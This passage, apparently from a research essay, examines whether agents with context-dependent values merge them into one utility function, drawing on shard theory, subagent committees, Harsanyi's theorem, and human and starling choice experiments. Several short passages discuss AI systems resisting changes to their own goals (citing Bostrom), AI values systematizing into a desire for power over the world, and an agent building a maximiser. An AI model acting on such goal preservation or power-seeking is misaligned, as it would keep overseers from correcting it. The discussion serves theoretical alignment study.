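*Social Welfare under Heterogeneous Time Preferences* (Bahmani, Paul and colleagues, 2026) shows that an agent maximising the sum of its principals' discounted rewards needs no record of history beyond the number of time steps that have passed, provided each principal has a constant discount factor. In the paper's example, Alice and Bob own a hotel that earns each of them $3 million a year. They can expand it at a cost of $1 million each, after which each earns $6 million a year. Alice's discount factor is 2/3 and Bob's is 1/3, so Alice would expand at once, while Bob never would. Their combined discounted earnings are $13 million if they expand at once, $13.5 million if they never do, and about $14.1 million if they wait two years, which is the best plan.

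The hotel is in the same state in each of those years, and Alice and Bob always earn the same amount, but the best action changes because Bob's impatience counts for less each year. Bahmani and colleagues prove that the most patient principal's preferences eventually govern every choice, while the others' preferences only break ties. An older result of this kind in economics, from Blume and Easley's *If You're so Smart, why Aren't You Rich?* (2006), is that in any Pareto-optimal allocation of goods, discount factors and beliefs alone determine which consumers survive in the long run.

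The same problem arises in recent work on practical settings. *Equilibrium singular dividend control under ambiguity aggregation of heterogeneous discount rates* (2026) considers a company whose shareholders discount future dividends at different rates, and notes that even a simple weighted average of their discount functions produces time inconsistency. For example, with equally weighted discount factors of 0.9 and 0.6, the average falls by 25% over the first step but by only about 13% between the fifth and the sixth, so a delay that seems too long if it starts today may seem acceptable if it starts later. *Towards Pareto-Optimal Tool-Integrated Agents with Pareto Ranking Policy Optimization* (2026), which is about training AI agents to use tools, defines the training problem with a separate discount factor for each objective. Pitis's theorem would apply if designers set those factors to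 different values and wanted to combine the objectives into one.

Millner and Heal show that the shifting weights are equivalent to constant weights on each person's lifetime utility, counted from a fixed starting date. This supports the claim that the objective itself doesn't change, but the starting date matters, because an agent that started five days later with equal weights would make different choices on the same day. Pitis also worries that time consistency lets the first day's preferences determine everything that follows, even if the agent's preferences change.

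He proposes a compromise in which the agent gradually forgets its old weights in favour of its current ones. Over the first ten days of his example, the agent comes to value an occasional day of play. If it follows only its original preferences, it plays once and then works forever, which is worth 3.200 by the first day's standards. If it ignores its past weights, it plays for five days and then every tenth day, which is worth 2.635. If it forgets at a rate of 2% a day, it plays once, works for 50 days and then plays every tenth day, which is worth 3.198. This last plan is only 0.002 worse than the first by the first day's standards, but an agent that follows it is not strictly time-consistent and no longer serves one fixed objective.

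### Shifts that remain unexplained

None of these explanations fits the adviser who pays on Monday to change a note and on Tuesday to change it back. It learns nothing new between the two payments, so neither a change of belief nor Critch's rule can explain the reversal. With constant discount factors, the weights move steadily towards the more patient goal, so candour couldn't lose weight every Tuesday and regain it every Monday. Those weights also change so that the agent will carry out its plan, whereas the adviser pays to undo its own plan.

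The agent with the doughnut and thinness shards is a less clear case. A fixed objective could partly explain why a nearby doughnut strengthens the doughnut shard, since that doughnut takes less effort to get. But a mirror strengthens the thinness shard without changing what a doughnut would do to the agent's figure. This could be a change of belief if the mirror shows the agent something it didn't know about its body, but a fixed objective can't explain the effect if the agent already knew exactly how it looked.

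Shifts caused by rewording that adds no information are even harder to explain with a fixed objective. The adviser gives different advice on an operation depending on whether it is told the survival rate or the death rate, yet it has the same resources in both cases and could be choosing on the same day. If it understands both descriptions, it also has the same beliefs about the operation.

Under Critch's rule, the wording itself counts as an observation. If two principals had given different probabilities to hearing the word "survive", hearing it would shift their weights even though it revealed nothing about the operation. An experimenter can prevent this by announcing in advance that a fair coin will decide the wording. Both principals then give each version a probability of one half, so the rule leaves their weights unchanged. If the adviser's recommendation still depends on how the coin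 lands, the wording is changing the adviser's weights in a way that none of these fixed objectives would produce.

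## Whether context-dependent values would merge into one objective

An adviser whose recommendation depends on a coin toss may well wish it didn't. If the adviser could alter itself, it might settle on one set of weights after reflection, and the aggregate coherence hypothesis would then be true of it. But DragonGod refused the pill that would turn its taker into an expected utility maximiser, and thought the pill would destroy most of what the person now cares about.

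How much a person would lose by taking the pill depends on which utility function it installs. In *contra strong coherence*, DragonGod specified a simple, unitary one. Someone with a hundred attachments has good reason to refuse a pill that leaves them caring only about the number of smiling faces. They would lose much less from a pill that kept all hundred attachments and made their relative weights the same in every context. A pill that installed the context-dependent formula U(x, c) with their present weights wouldn't change any of their choices.

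DragonGod's respondent asked whether pills that people might take for other reasons would increase coherence more often than they reduced it. If 60 of every 100 such pills made you one step more coherent and the other 40 made you one step less coherent, taking 100 would leave you about 20 steps more coherent. But a pill like the one DragonGod wanted, which weakens an unwelcome desire, doesn't make that desire's exchange rate the same in every context. If someone craves crisps four times as much at parties as at home, halving the craving in both places leaves it four times as strong at parties.

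Counting pills is also problematic because an agent with shifting weights judges each pill by the weights it has when it decides. At the office, the adviser might welcome a pill that fixed candour's weight at 0.8 everywhere. At the bedside, it might want a pill that reversed the change. It could alternate indefinitely unless some pill is acceptable in both settings.

### When values have something to trade

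Whether such a pill exists depends on the scope of the values. Suppose the adviser can answer either P or Q at the office and either R or S at the bedside. The last two columns use the same weights for candour and kindness as before, 0.8 and 0.2 at the office and 0.3 and 0.7 at the bedside.

| Room | Answer | Candour | Kindness | Score by office weights | Score by bedside weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
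| Office | P | 7 | 1 | 5.8 | 2.8 |
| Office | Q | 6 | 4 | 5.6 | 4.6 |
| Bedside | R | 1 | 7 | 2.2 | 5.2 |
| Bedside | S | 3 | 6 | 3.6 | 5.1 |

The adviser follows the weights of the room it is in, so it gives P and then R, for a total of 8 points of candour and 8 of kindness. Even without a trader tricking it, it ends up with less of both than it could have, because Q and S would have given 9 points of candour and 10 of kindness.

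This isn't a loss if the office weights concern only what people hear in offices, and the bedside weights only what they hear at bedsides. Changing P to Q lowers the score under the office weights by 0.2, and nothing that happens at the bedside can offset that. This kind of loss therefore gives the adviser no reason to merge the two sets of values.

Now suppose that both sets of weights are used to score every conversation, although each set determines the adviser's answers in only one room. Giving up 0.2 at the office then gains 1.4 at the bedside by the office weights, and giving up 0.1 at the bedside gains 1.8 at the office by the bedside weights. The next table adds up the scores of both answers under several arrangements.

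| Arrangement | Answers | Total by office weights | Total by bedside weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each room's weights rule there | P and R | 8.0 | 8.0 |
| Office weights rule everywhere | P and S | 9.4 | 7.9 |
| Bedside weights rule everywhere | Q and R | 7.8 | 9.8 |
| A coin decides which weights rule everywhere | P and S, or Q and R | 8.6 | 8.85 |
| Bargain | Q and S | 9.2 | 9.7 |

At the bedside, the adviser would refuse a pill that fixes candour's weight at 0.8, because it lowers the total there from 8.0 to 7.9. At the office, the adviser would refuse the opposite pill. But in either room the adviser would take a pill that fixes candour's weight anywhere between 1/3 and 3/4, because it leads to Q and S. The values under pressure to merge are therefore those that concern the whole world but influence choice only in some contexts.

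Some sets of choices allow no bargain. If the adviser can give either the original blunt answer or the original gentle one in both places, it is blunt at the office and gentle at the bedside, and any change that raises the total under one set of weights lowers it under the other. The gains from a bargain come from choices where a small loss under one context's weights brings a large gain under the other's.

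The adviser also has to keep the bargain. After giving Q at the office, it will still prefer R to S at the bedside, by 0.1. If it then gives R, the total by the office weights falls to 7.8, which is worse than with no bargain. The bedside weights also have no influence at the office, so the adviser can't bargain there unless something represents them. Imagining a frightened patient might do this, if it activates some of the concern that a real patient would.

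### What Harsanyi's theorem adds

Economists have a theorem about the form that such a merger must take. John Harsanyi proved in 1955 that a group's utility function is a weighted sum of its members' utility functions, plus a constant, under three conditions:

1. Each member's preferences over gambles satisfy the von Neumann–Morgenstern assumptions.
2. The group's preferences satisfy them too.
3. If every member is indifferent between two gambles, so is the group.

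If the group also favours any change that some members prefer and none opposes, all the weights can be positive. The theorem takes the probabilities in the gambles as given, so it doesn't cover members who disagree about them, like Critch's Alice and Bob.

Under the third condition, the group's expected utility depends only on the members' expected utilities. Mixing two gambles in equal parts averages each member's expected utility, and it averages the group's too. The group's expected utility must therefore be a weighted sum of the members' expected utilities plus a constant.

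Treat the adviser's two sets of weights as two members, and let *m* be the share that the office member gets in the merger. Candour's weight in the merged objective is then

0.8*m* + 0.3(1 − *m*) = 0.3 + 0.5*m*.

With equal shares, candour's weight is 0.55, just above the 7/13 (about 0.54) required for the blunt answer in the original example, so the merged adviser is blunt with both colleagues and patients. If the office member's share is 0.4, candour's weight falls to 0.5 and the adviser gives everyone the gentle answer.

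Harsanyi's theorem doesn't determine what share each set of weights gets in the merged objective. The adviser could base the shares on how many hours it spends in each room, or on which set would have more power to block a deal. Even "equal shares" isn't well defined until the adviser has a common scale for the two sets.

The theorem also can't show that a merger will happen, because it assumes the group already satisfies the von Neumann–Morgenstern assumptions. The economist Peter Diamond objected to that assumption in 1967. If two people have equal claims to something indivisible, a group may prefer tossing a coin to handing it to either of them, which violates independence. An adviser that wanted to be fair to both of its members might likewise prefer tossing a coin to decide which of them should rule. In the example, though, the coin toss does worse than the bargain by both sets of weights,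 so fairness alone isn't a reason to choose it.

### Committees with vetoes

A mind with several values might also keep them separate instead of merging them into one objective. *Why Subagents?* describes an agent that prefers pepperoni or mushroom pizza to plain cheese, and prefers both toppings together to either alone. It has a preferential gap between pepperoni and mushroom and keeps whichever it has. Wentworth explains this with two subagents, one that wants pepperoni and one that wants mushroom, each with a veto over any change.

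He shows that a committee of utility maximisers that must agree unanimously can reproduce any agent's preferences, provided the agent has finitely many options and its preferences contain no cycles. Each member ranks the options on its own scale, and the committee accepts a change only if it leaves no member worse off. The pizza agent needs two members, and more complicated preferences may need more.

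The model can also handle preferences that depend on history. Someone might prefer New York to Boston after arriving from Washington, but Boston to New York after arriving from Philadelphia. Wentworth splits New York into two states, one for each route. A defender of the single objective does much the same by including the context in the outcome. The traveller can't change which city they came from, so they never choose between the two versions of New York, and the committee doesn't need a preference between them. Wentworth's main example is a financial market, whose hidden history is the distribution of wealth among its traders. He suggests that human behaviour may also approximate such a committee's choices.

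In *Is “Strong Coherence” Anti-Natural?*, DragonGod called subagents "very close to being an ideal model of agency" and left them out of the critique. Elsewhere, DragonGod objected that human preferences change over time and activate to different degrees in different contexts, which a committee of subagents with fixed members doesn't capture.

The adviser avoids the money pump if both of its members are always active. When a trader at the office offers a candour token for 3 kindness tokens, the office member would gain 0.2 but the bedside member would lose 1.8, so the bedside member vetoes the trade. If the bedside member is inactive at the office, as shard theory implies, it cannot veto the trade.

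However, a full committee that started with P and R would keep both if it considered one answer at a time, even though it would accept changing to Q and S together. The office member would veto the change from P to Q, and the bedside member would veto the change from R to S.

### Contracts between subagents

In *Why Not Subagents?*, Wentworth and Lorell use bargains of this kind to argue that a committee has a reason to turn itself into a single maximiser. In their example, the two of them, John and David, choose a pizza together. Both like sausage best and plain cheese least, but they disagree about the toppings in between.

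| Topping | David's utility | John's utility |
|---|---|---|
| Mushroom | 1 | 2 |
| Pepperoni | 2 | 3 |
| Anchovy | 3 | 1 |

John vetoes any swap from mushroom to anchovy, and David vetoes any swap from anchovy to pepperoni. Both would rather have pepperoni than mushroom, but their vetoes prevent them from reaching it through anchovy. So they sign a contract to give up one veto each. The pair now has a complete ranking, with pepperoni above anchovy and anchovy above mushroom.

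The contract may be unfair if one kind of offer is more common. Suppose John and David expect 100 chances to swap mushroom for anchovy and 200 to swap anchovy for pepperoni. If both always give up their vetoes, John gains 300 points of utility and David gains nothing. Wentworth and Lorell solve this by randomising when the contract is signed. If David gives up his veto with a probability of one half, the expected result is 100 swaps of each kind. The number of anchovy pizzas then stays the same, 100 mushroom pizzas are replaced by pepperoni, and John and David gain 100 points each.

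This trick works whenever a system prefers B to A and has no preference between C and either of them. Wentworth and Lorell call such preferences strongly incomplete. If a system has no such trio, its options fall into groups that it can rank from worst to best, and each group's rank serves as its utility. By their argument, a system either could improve its results with a contract or already maximises a utility function.

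They assume that both parties expect the same offers. If John and David disagreed about how often anchovy would be offered, there might be no probability that both would accept, although they could perhaps bet on their disagreement. The value of a pizza may also change as the chances to trade it run out, so the contract may have to specify how to respond to new information. As Thornley pointed out, an agent with a less short-sighted rule for handling its missing preferences may not need a contract.

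An agent that wants to merge its preferences may find it hard to work out how. One commenter on *Is "Strong Coherence" Anti-Natural?* said that making incoherent preferences coherent appears to take a great deal of computation. Ten options have 3,628,800 possible rankings, and nobody knows a fast way, in general, to find the one that overturns the fewest of an agent's existing preferences between pairs. A real agent would probably settle for an approximation, or fix only the conflicts that do it the most harm.

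### Utility as a yardstick

In a LessWrong discussion, another participant asked Turner whether an agent's shards would eventually agree on a compromise utility function, or whether one coalition would take over. Turner answered that a wide range of shard-based minds will settle into being expected utility maximisers, though he called this a somewhat mild statement.

In his example, a person who values dogs and diamonds daydreams about dogs at work, does worse in life as a result, and ends up with fewer of both. Given enough time and the ability to change themselves, both shards would favour a way of deciding that avoids this.

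Turner thinks of the resulting utility function as a yardstick the agent makes for its own use. The shards would reject any function if they could foresee that following it would fill the universe with tiny dog-like and diamond-like shapes. He also thinks the agent would become coherent first in the kinds of situations it expects, and wouldn't waste effort working out what to do in strange ones it never expects to meet.

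The questioner wondered why the shards would stop short of merging into one explicit utility function. A function that represented both values would prevent conflicts even in unforeseen situations, and would help the agent merge with others like it. The shards might choose a bad function by mistake, or competition might force them to merge before they were ready. A function that suited the AI's shards also might not suit humans.

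DragonGod used Turner's standard to argue against strong coherence, but Turner, in his answer, concedes much of what the aggregate coherence hypothesis predicts about reflection. There is still room for disagreement, because Turner denies elsewhere that he would use one utility function in all contexts. An agent could have a single objective for its ordinary life but no settled way to trade its values off against each other in a situation it has never considered.

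A comment under *contra strong coherence*, apparently by the contributor cfoster0, takes a similar position. It argues that goal-directedness is natural in the AI agents people will eventually build, and that in agents that learn, it takes the form of shards. Such agents become more coherent as their shards stop interfering with one another, and they tend to resolve the conflicts they notice, at least those among the things they care about most. On this view, however, they won't need or want to become utility maximisers "globally", because that would mean changing themselves in ways their existing preferences oppose.

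DragonGod strongly approved of the comment but doubted the first point, preferring not to call shard-like behaviour goal-directed. Reconciling the fourth point with the fifth is harder. The adviser can resolve its conflict over Q and S by agreeing on an exchange rate for those two conversations, without deciding what to do in others. But each new conflict gives it a reason to extend the agreement. How far the agreement spreads depends on how many of the adviser's values have consequences outside their own contexts, and the comment doesn't settle that.

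### Merging for the sake of simplicity

Values might also merge without a bargain. In *Value systematization*, the AI researcher Richard Ngo describes how an agent can come to see its old values as special cases of a simpler value with a broader scope. He compares this to the way physicists came to see Newton's mechanics as a special case of general relativity. Just as a scientist balances simplicity against fit with the data, the agent balances simplicity against conservatism, Ngo's term for keeping the values and goals it already has.

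The adviser might decide, for example, that candour and kindness were both ways of telling people what they can use. A list of mistakes is useful to a colleague but not to a frightened patient, so this one value leads to both of the original choices. It would also apply in both settings even if each old value had been confined to its own context, with no trade-off between them. But the new value may conflict with an old one. If the colleague's draft has already gone to print, the list of mistakes is no longer useful, although the weights the adviser used in the office would still have favoured handing it over.

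Ngo's clearest human example is utilitarianism, which starts from common moral intuitions and replaces many of them with a concern for total welfare. Utilitarians have to accept some conclusions that most people reject, so he thinks utilitarianism mainly attracts people who care much more about simplicity than about preserving their existing values. He also notes that people rarely feel a need to systematize their taste in food. One commenter doubted that many self-described utilitarians have unified values, and suspected that a verbal part of their mind conflicts with other parts and sometimes suppresses them.

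The same process could lead to quite different objectives in an AI system. Ngo suggests that curiosity, a desire for more tools and a habit of stockpiling resources might become a single desire for power over the world. Obedience and human morality might become a desire to do what people would have wanted under ideal conditions. He expects AI systems to systematize less than humans do, because human brains are more limited in size and data and so have a greater need for simplicity.

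Simplification can also make values narrower, which Ngo calls value concretization. Suppose a system has learned to acquire resources, and then trains only on tasks where money is the one resource. If "acquire money" is simpler to represent, it may replace the broader value. The two processes can work together. Once an agent has combined all but one of its values, the remaining one looks disproportionately complex, and the agent may drop it. The agent would then have a single objective, but that objective might give no weight to a value that had a positive weight in Harsanyi's sum.

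Another commenter asked why conflicting values need to be systematized, when people usually go with whichever feels stronger in the moment. That describes an agent with context-dependent weights fairly well. Part of Ngo's answer is that unsystematized values often don't apply to a new case or don't clearly determine what to do. He gives the example of religious scholars who endlessly debate how an ancient rule applies to modern life. Such debates take time and effort, but an agent that rarely meets new cases would have less reason to systematize its values to avoid them.

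A commenter replying to DragonGod on *Is “Strong Coherence” Anti-Natural?* suggested that an agent might value something fixed that is too big to fit inside its mind, and understand different parts of it at different times. Its values would then appear to change even though what it valued stayed the same. DragonGod answered that no single function of any size would describe the agent's values. The commenter had in mind something more abstract, which people infer from the values they already have.

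In the later *Coalitional agency*, Ngo gives two possible reasons why values might not converge on one simple goal. Humans may try to prevent it, and AI systems may try to prevent it themselves. The second reason relies on the philosopher Nick Bostrom's argument that agents with very different goals all have a reason to keep their own goals, since a future self with other goals probably won't pursue the present ones.

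This argument can count for or against a merger, depending on the terms. An adviser acting on the bedside values has a reason to resist a takeover by the office weights, which would lower the total under those values from 8.0 to 7.9, but not to resist the bargain, which would raise it to 9.7. An agent that protects its current values may therefore prevent one value from absorbing the others while still accepting a compromise between them.

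### Building a maximiser instead

One commenter under *contra strong coherence* asked what use DragonGod's argument was if an agent that never changes itself may still build a maximiser. The commenter said DragonGod would need to show that agents with malleable values never build maximisers. The commenter considered this a much stronger claim, close to saying that such agents will never build general AI with a new design, which humans were already trying to do.

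Context-dependent values may make this easier. While at the office, the adviser could set up an automatic system that answers everyone using the office weights. The system would then give patients the blunt answer, which scores 4.4 by the bedside weights, instead of the gentle one, which scores 7.5. The adviser could do this without changing any of its values, because it would only have to act on the office weights once, while they applied.

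The commenter also suggested that things might turn out well if optimisers with fixed goals acted like laws of nature, using resources efficiently to support many societies of people whose values keep changing. The optimisers' goals could even refer to whatever those people eventually come to value. But the commenter thought that a good reason not to build a dangerous optimiser doesn't stop anyone from building it, especially in a disorganised society.

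DragonGod suggested that the argument about the pill might extend to building a maximiser. An agent that created a maximiser would do badly by its own present values, just as it would if it became one. That gives a careful agent a reason not to build one, but it doesn't cover agents that make mistakes or compete with one another. DragonGod's other reply, that nobody knows how to design a competent maximiser, holds only until some human or AI learns how.

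## How to tell the views apart, and what tests on people and animals found

An agent that has merged its values behaves differently from one that hasn't only in some situations. The adviser's two original choices fit both a single objective and two conflicting sets of weights, so an observer needs a situation in which the single objective would lead to a different choice than the conflicting weights would.

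### Five models and their predictions

The adviser might have fixed weights, a single objective that takes the context as an input, or context-dependent values and no planning across contexts. Its choices might also vary partly by chance. It could have several consistent rankings of the options, with chance determining which one it follows for each choice (a mixture of latent orderings), or a single ranking that it sometimes fails to follow (one ordering plus noise).

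| Model | Exchange rates in two contexts | Choices that affect another context | Choices in a new context | A change that carries no information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed weights | The same | The same wherever the agent makes them | The old exchange rate carries over | No effect |
| One objective with context as an input | May differ | The same wherever the agent makes them | Follow from the features the objective depends on | No effect |
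| Context-dependent values, no planning across contexts | May differ | The agent may reverse them later, and won't pay to prevent this | Predictable only if a simple rule sets the weights | May have an effect |
| Random mixture of orderings | Vary by chance, with the same spread in both | Vary by chance | The same mixture carries over | No effect on how often the agent picks each option |
| One ordering plus noise | The same, apart from errors | The same, apart from errors | The old ranking carries over, with errors | No effect on how often the agent picks each option |

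The predictions for a single objective assume that investigators have listed its possible inputs in advance.

A mixture and noise can look alike, because both make an agent choose differently on different occasions. One way to tell them apart is to offer an option that is worse than another in every respect. The original blunt answer, X, scores 10 for candour and 2 for kindness. Suppose the adviser could also give a clumsier version that scores 9 and 1. Every ordering that favours both candour and kindness ranks X above the clumsy version, so a mixture of such orderings never produces that choice, but noise can. If the adviser picks each answer with a probability proportional to exp(U), it will choose the clumsy version, which is 1 point worse, over X about 27% of the time. Such errors become rarer as the gap grows. At the office, the gentle answer is 3.4 points behind X, so the adviser would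 choose it over X only about 3% of the time.

### Four tests

One test compares how many kindness tokens the adviser will give up for a candour token at the office and at the bedside. Investigators give it the same tokens in each room, valid only for conversations there, and raise the price of a candour token until it stops buying. It stops at 4 kindness tokens at the office and 3/7 at the bedside. This difference rules out fixed weights, and also a single ordering plus noise if the gap is too large for errors to explain. It also rules out a random mixture of weights if the mixture is the same in both rooms. An adviser that followed its office weights half the time and its bedside weights the other half would accept a price of 2 about half the time in either room.

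This test doesn't distinguish a single objective from weights that conflict, because that requires choices in one context that affect another. The adviser's note to a patient is one such choice. Investigators could also offer to sell the adviser a seal that stops anyone from changing the note. An adviser with a single objective wants the same note wherever the adviser is, so it has no reason to buy the seal. An adviser whose weights depend on its own location, and who doesn't plan ahead, doesn't buy the seal either, but changes the note at the bedside.

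An adviser that foresaw the change would give up to 17 kindness tokens for the seal, because X beats Y by 3.4 points on the office weights and each token is worth 0.2 points there. Buying the seal is evidence that the adviser's weights conflict and that it knows they do. An adviser with one ordering might also buy a seal if it expected to make a mistake, but it would usually want to seal the same answer in both rooms.

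Another test is to fit each model to some choices and see how well it predicts others, with a penalty for complexity. Suppose the adviser has fifty conversations in each room and is blunt in 45 at the office and 5 at the bedside. With one rate of bluntness for both rooms, a model predicts no better than a coin toss, and recording the choices takes 100 bits. With a separate rate for each room, it takes about 47. A common penalty, the Bayesian information criterion, adds half the logarithm of the number of choices for each parameter, or about 3.3 bits here. The totals are about 103 bits for one rate and 54 for two. A model with a separate parameter for every conversation predicts the choices perfectly, but its penalty is about 332 bits.

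In a new setting, such as the garden, fixed weights, a mixture, and one ordering plus noise all predict that the adviser will treat colleagues and patients alike. If the adviser is instead blunt with colleagues and gentle with patients, either of the other two models could be right. The test therefore rules out models that merely memorise choices, but it doesn't settle the main dispute.

The last test changes something that carries no information. For example, an announced coin toss decides whether the adviser hears an operation's survival rate or its death rate. With 100 consultations under each wording, chance alone would produce a gap of more than about 14 percentage points in how often it recommends the operation only one time in twenty. If the gap is 40 points, only the context-dependent model fits out of the five, unless a defender of the single objective accepts that the wording matters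 in itself.

### Consistency within one setting

Economists have mostly tested whether a person's choices fit any utility function. Choi, Kariv and colleagues (2014), in *Who Is (More) Rational?*, gave 1,182 adults in the Netherlands 25 choices each. In each round, a person divided points between a blue account and a red one, and the relative price of points in the two accounts changed from round to round. The computer then picked either account with equal probability, and only the points in that account counted. At the end, it picked one round at random and paid €0.25 for each point that counted in that round.

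The test relies on a theorem that Sydney Afriat published in 1967. If a person picks one bundle of goods when they could have afforded another, the choice reveals that they like the first at least as much. Afriat proved that some utility function under which more is better fits a finite set of such choices exactly when the choices never contradict one another, directly or through a chain of comparisons.

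Suppose someone has 100 tokens to spend. A blue point costs 1 token and a red point costs 2, and they buy 20 blue points and 40 red ones. Then the prices swap, and they buy 40 blue points and 20 red ones. Each time, the other bundle would have cost only 80 tokens, so each choice implies that they prefer the bundle they bought, and the two choices contradict each other. Afriat's index measures how far every budget would have to shrink for such contradictions to disappear. Here it is 0.80, because at 80% of the budget neither purchase reveals a strict preference. A trader could also use this person as a money pump, making 40 tokens in total by buying each bundle when it was cheap and selling it to them when it was expensive.

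Choi and colleagues report that the Dutch participants had an average consistency index of 0.881, while 25,000 simulated people who chose at random averaged 0.659. Only 22.8% of the participants made no contradictory choices, but 45.2% scored above 0.95, a threshold that the economist Hal Varian had suggested for treating people as close enough to maximisers. A score one standard deviation higher was associated with 15–19% more household wealth, after adjusting for income, education and other characteristics.

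These results rule out purely random choice and, for the other 77% of participants, error-free maximisation. They fit a single preference ordering plus noise well. But all 25 choices took place in one setting, so they are weak evidence about whether a person's weights would change in another. Choi and colleagues point out that choices that depend on a hidden variable will still pass the test if the variable stays fixed, but may fail if it changes. A person with perfectly consistent weights at work and quite different ones at home could therefore score 1 in both places.

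The two colours allow a rough version of the test with an uninformative change. Each account was equally likely to pay, so a person who cares only about money has no reason to treat blue differently from red. Choi and colleagues combined each person's choices with a mirror image in which the colours were swapped, and the average index fell from 0.881 to 0.733. Adding the mirror image could not have raised the index, and careless errors would have lowered it somewhat. But the comparison also detects people whose choices look consistent only because the utility function depends on colour. For example, someone who puts every point in the blue account, even when blue points cost more, scores a perfect 1 on the original test.

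Other studies have also found that people's choices are largely consistent, with some contradictions. In *The neural computation of inconsistent choice behavior*, every participant contradicted themselves at least once, but the median was 59 contradictions, compared with about 4,570 for simulated random choosers. *A moral trade-off system produces intuitive judgments that are rational and coherent* applied the same test to conflicts between moral values in 21 scenarios, where a person could make up to 152 contradictory judgments, and concluded that people's judgments were coherent. This is evidence that people have a stable way to trade off moral values, at least within one series of similar questions.

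Hunger is one possible second context. *Objective Physiological Measurements but Not Subjective Reports Moderate the Effect of Hunger* found no significant effect of hunger on consistency in the same kind of budget task. This shows only that hungry people contradict themselves about as often as others do, and their exchange rates could still differ from the ones they have after eating.

### Exchange rates between settings

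A better test checks whether choices that are consistent within each of two settings stay consistent when combined. *For Love or Reward?* applied this test to giving to parents and giving to strangers. When the analysis treated these as separate goods, people's choices were close to consistent, and a trader could have extracted little money by exploiting the inconsistencies. When it pooled the choices, counting tokens given to a parent and to a stranger as the same good, the contradictions were much more severe.

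This result rules out a single fixed exchange rate between one's own money and other people's. Noise is also a poor explanation, because the choices for each recipient were orderly. But the result is not evidence against a single objective that includes who receives the money. Most people think it matters whether their mother or a stranger gets the money, and under Broome's rule this is a good reason to treat the two gifts as different outcomes.

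Surveys can cover a wider range of values, although they ask people what matters to them instead of observing their choices. Daniel, Schiefer and Knafo (2012), in *One and Not the Same*, asked teenagers in Israel and Germany to rate the same values in different roles, such as how important it was to be creative "as a family member", "as a student" and as an Israeli or German. The questionnaire had three items each for achievement, benevolence, conformity and self-direction. Among 2,008 teenagers from the majority groups, correlations between ratings of the same value in different roles ranged from 0.21 to 0.60.

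A correlation of this kind shows whether teenagers who rate a value highly in one role, compared with their peers, also do so in another, but not whether the weights stay the same. If every teenager cared half as much about achievement at home as at school, the correlation would be 1. The averages are more relevant here. An earlier study by Daniel and Knafo found that people rated achievement high and benevolence low as students, while as family members they emphasised benevolence, conformity and tradition and gave little importance to self-direction.

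Noise accounts for some of the variation between roles. The three items for each value had an average reliability of 0.65, so even perfectly stable values would correlate at only about 0.65 across roles. A correlation of 0.60 is close to that limit, but 0.21 is far below it. Noise is an even worse explanation for a result from minority groups in Germany, whose self-direction and conformity as ethnic group members correlated negatively with the same values in other roles. Random errors push a correlation towards zero and can't reliably make it negative.

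The surveys are therefore evidence against fixed weights and against one ordering plus noise. They can't distinguish a single objective from conflicting values, because a teenager with a single objective may sensibly think that school calls for achievement and home calls for kindness. Daniel and colleagues also adjusted each rating for the teenager's average in that role, so the ratings can be compared within a role but not between roles. To find a common scale, researchers would have to ask teenagers, both at school and at home, how they would settle clashes, such as whether to study for an exam or look after a sick brother.

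In *Value-differentiation and self-esteem among majority and immigrant youth*, Daniel, Boehnke and Knafo-Noam studied 4,007 adolescents in Israel and found that those whose values varied more across contexts tended to have lower self-esteem. If the variation lowers self-esteem, people could have a reason to merge their values. But low self-esteem could instead cause the variation, or a difficult move between cultures could cause both.

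### A worse option that changes the choice

Regularity is the principle that adding an option should not make an existing option more likely to be chosen. Two of the five models that allow for chance imply it. In a mixture of orderings, an option is chosen only when it ranks highest in the randomly selected ordering, and adding another option can't raise its rank. With noise of the form exp(β × U), each option's probability is its own exp(β × U) divided by the total for all options, so a new option increases the total and lowers every existing option's probability.

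Huber, Payne and Puto reported in 1982 that people violate regularity. In their "attraction effect", adding a decoy that is clearly worse than one option, but not clearly worse than the other, makes people choose the first option more often. *Deviations of rational choice* describes an example by Simonson and Tversky in which 36% of people chose a nice pen over $6. In another group, which could also choose a plain pen, 46% took the nice pen and 2% took the plain one.

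If the two groups were alike, this result can't be explained by fixed weights, a fixed mixture of orderings, or one ordering plus ordinary noise. Context-dependent values can explain it, since the plain pen may draw attention to the nice pen's quality. A single objective can explain it only if the plain pen changes what the nice pen is worth, perhaps by showing the chooser that the nice pen is better than most. To test the adviser for the same effect, investigators could add an answer that scores 3 for candour and 8 for kindness, which makes it less candid and less kind than the gentle answer but kinder than the blunt one. If the adviser then gives the gentle answer more often, it violates regularity.

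Later work suggests that the effect is real but fragile. *The attraction effect in perceptual decision-making* (Rath, Srinivasan and Srivastava, 2025) cites reports of it in honeybees, hummingbirds and slime moulds. It also describes a careful experiment with films, which met the known conditions for the effect but did not find it. Some experiments in which people judged the sizes of shapes found the reverse.

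Rath and colleagues think that many of these decoys weren't decoys. A decoy rectangle may be designed to be worse than the target but not the competitor, yet people who compare areas will see that it is smaller than both. The researchers therefore designed star-like shapes for which people could easily tell that the decoy was worse than the target, but less easily that it was worse than the competitor. In a triangular layout, the stars produced the attraction effect, while rectangles produced no effect overall. On this account, the decoy helps the target because people can easily tell that the target is better when they compare the two.

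The effect is also small for many individuals. In *Attraction to similar options*, 38 people chose the option favoured by the decoy 52% of the time on average, compared with 50% by chance. Only seven of them individually differed significantly from chance, and two of those seven chose the favoured option less often than chance. In a group of 38, about two people would reach the usual significance threshold by luck. The attraction effect is therefore good evidence that one ordering plus noise doesn't describe everyone, but that model may be close enough for most people in this experiment.

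### What starlings learn about food

Animal experiments can control the context in which an individual first learns what an option is worth, which human studies can rarely do. Pompilio and Kacelnik (2010), in *Context-dependent utility overrides absolute memory as a determinant of choice*, trained starlings to peck coloured or patterned keys for food. In one context, the birds met key A, which delivered food after 5 seconds, and key B, which took 10. In another, they met key C, which took 10 seconds, and key D, which took 20. The keys appeared one at a time, so the birds made no choices during training.

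The experimenters then offered B and C together. Both keys delivered the same food after the same delay, but the birds preferred C, which had been the better of its pair. Their pecking peaked at about 10 seconds for both keys, so they had remembered the delays correctly. In a further test, B's delay was still 10 seconds, but C's had been 14 seconds from the start. The birds showed no preference, but they preferred B once they had experienced both keys in the same context.

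Vasconcelos, Monteiro and Kacelnik (2013), in *Context-Dependent Preferences in Starlings*, repeated the main test with seven birds. The birds chose C over B 69.7% of the time but chose C over A only 19.8% of the time, so the length of the delay still mattered. The experimenters also predicted these choices from how quickly each bird had pecked each key when it appeared alone. They assumed that each key triggers its own response and that the bird pecks whichever key triggers the quicker one. The predicted rates of choosing C were 70.3% against B, which is almost exactly right, and 37.9% against A, which is too high.

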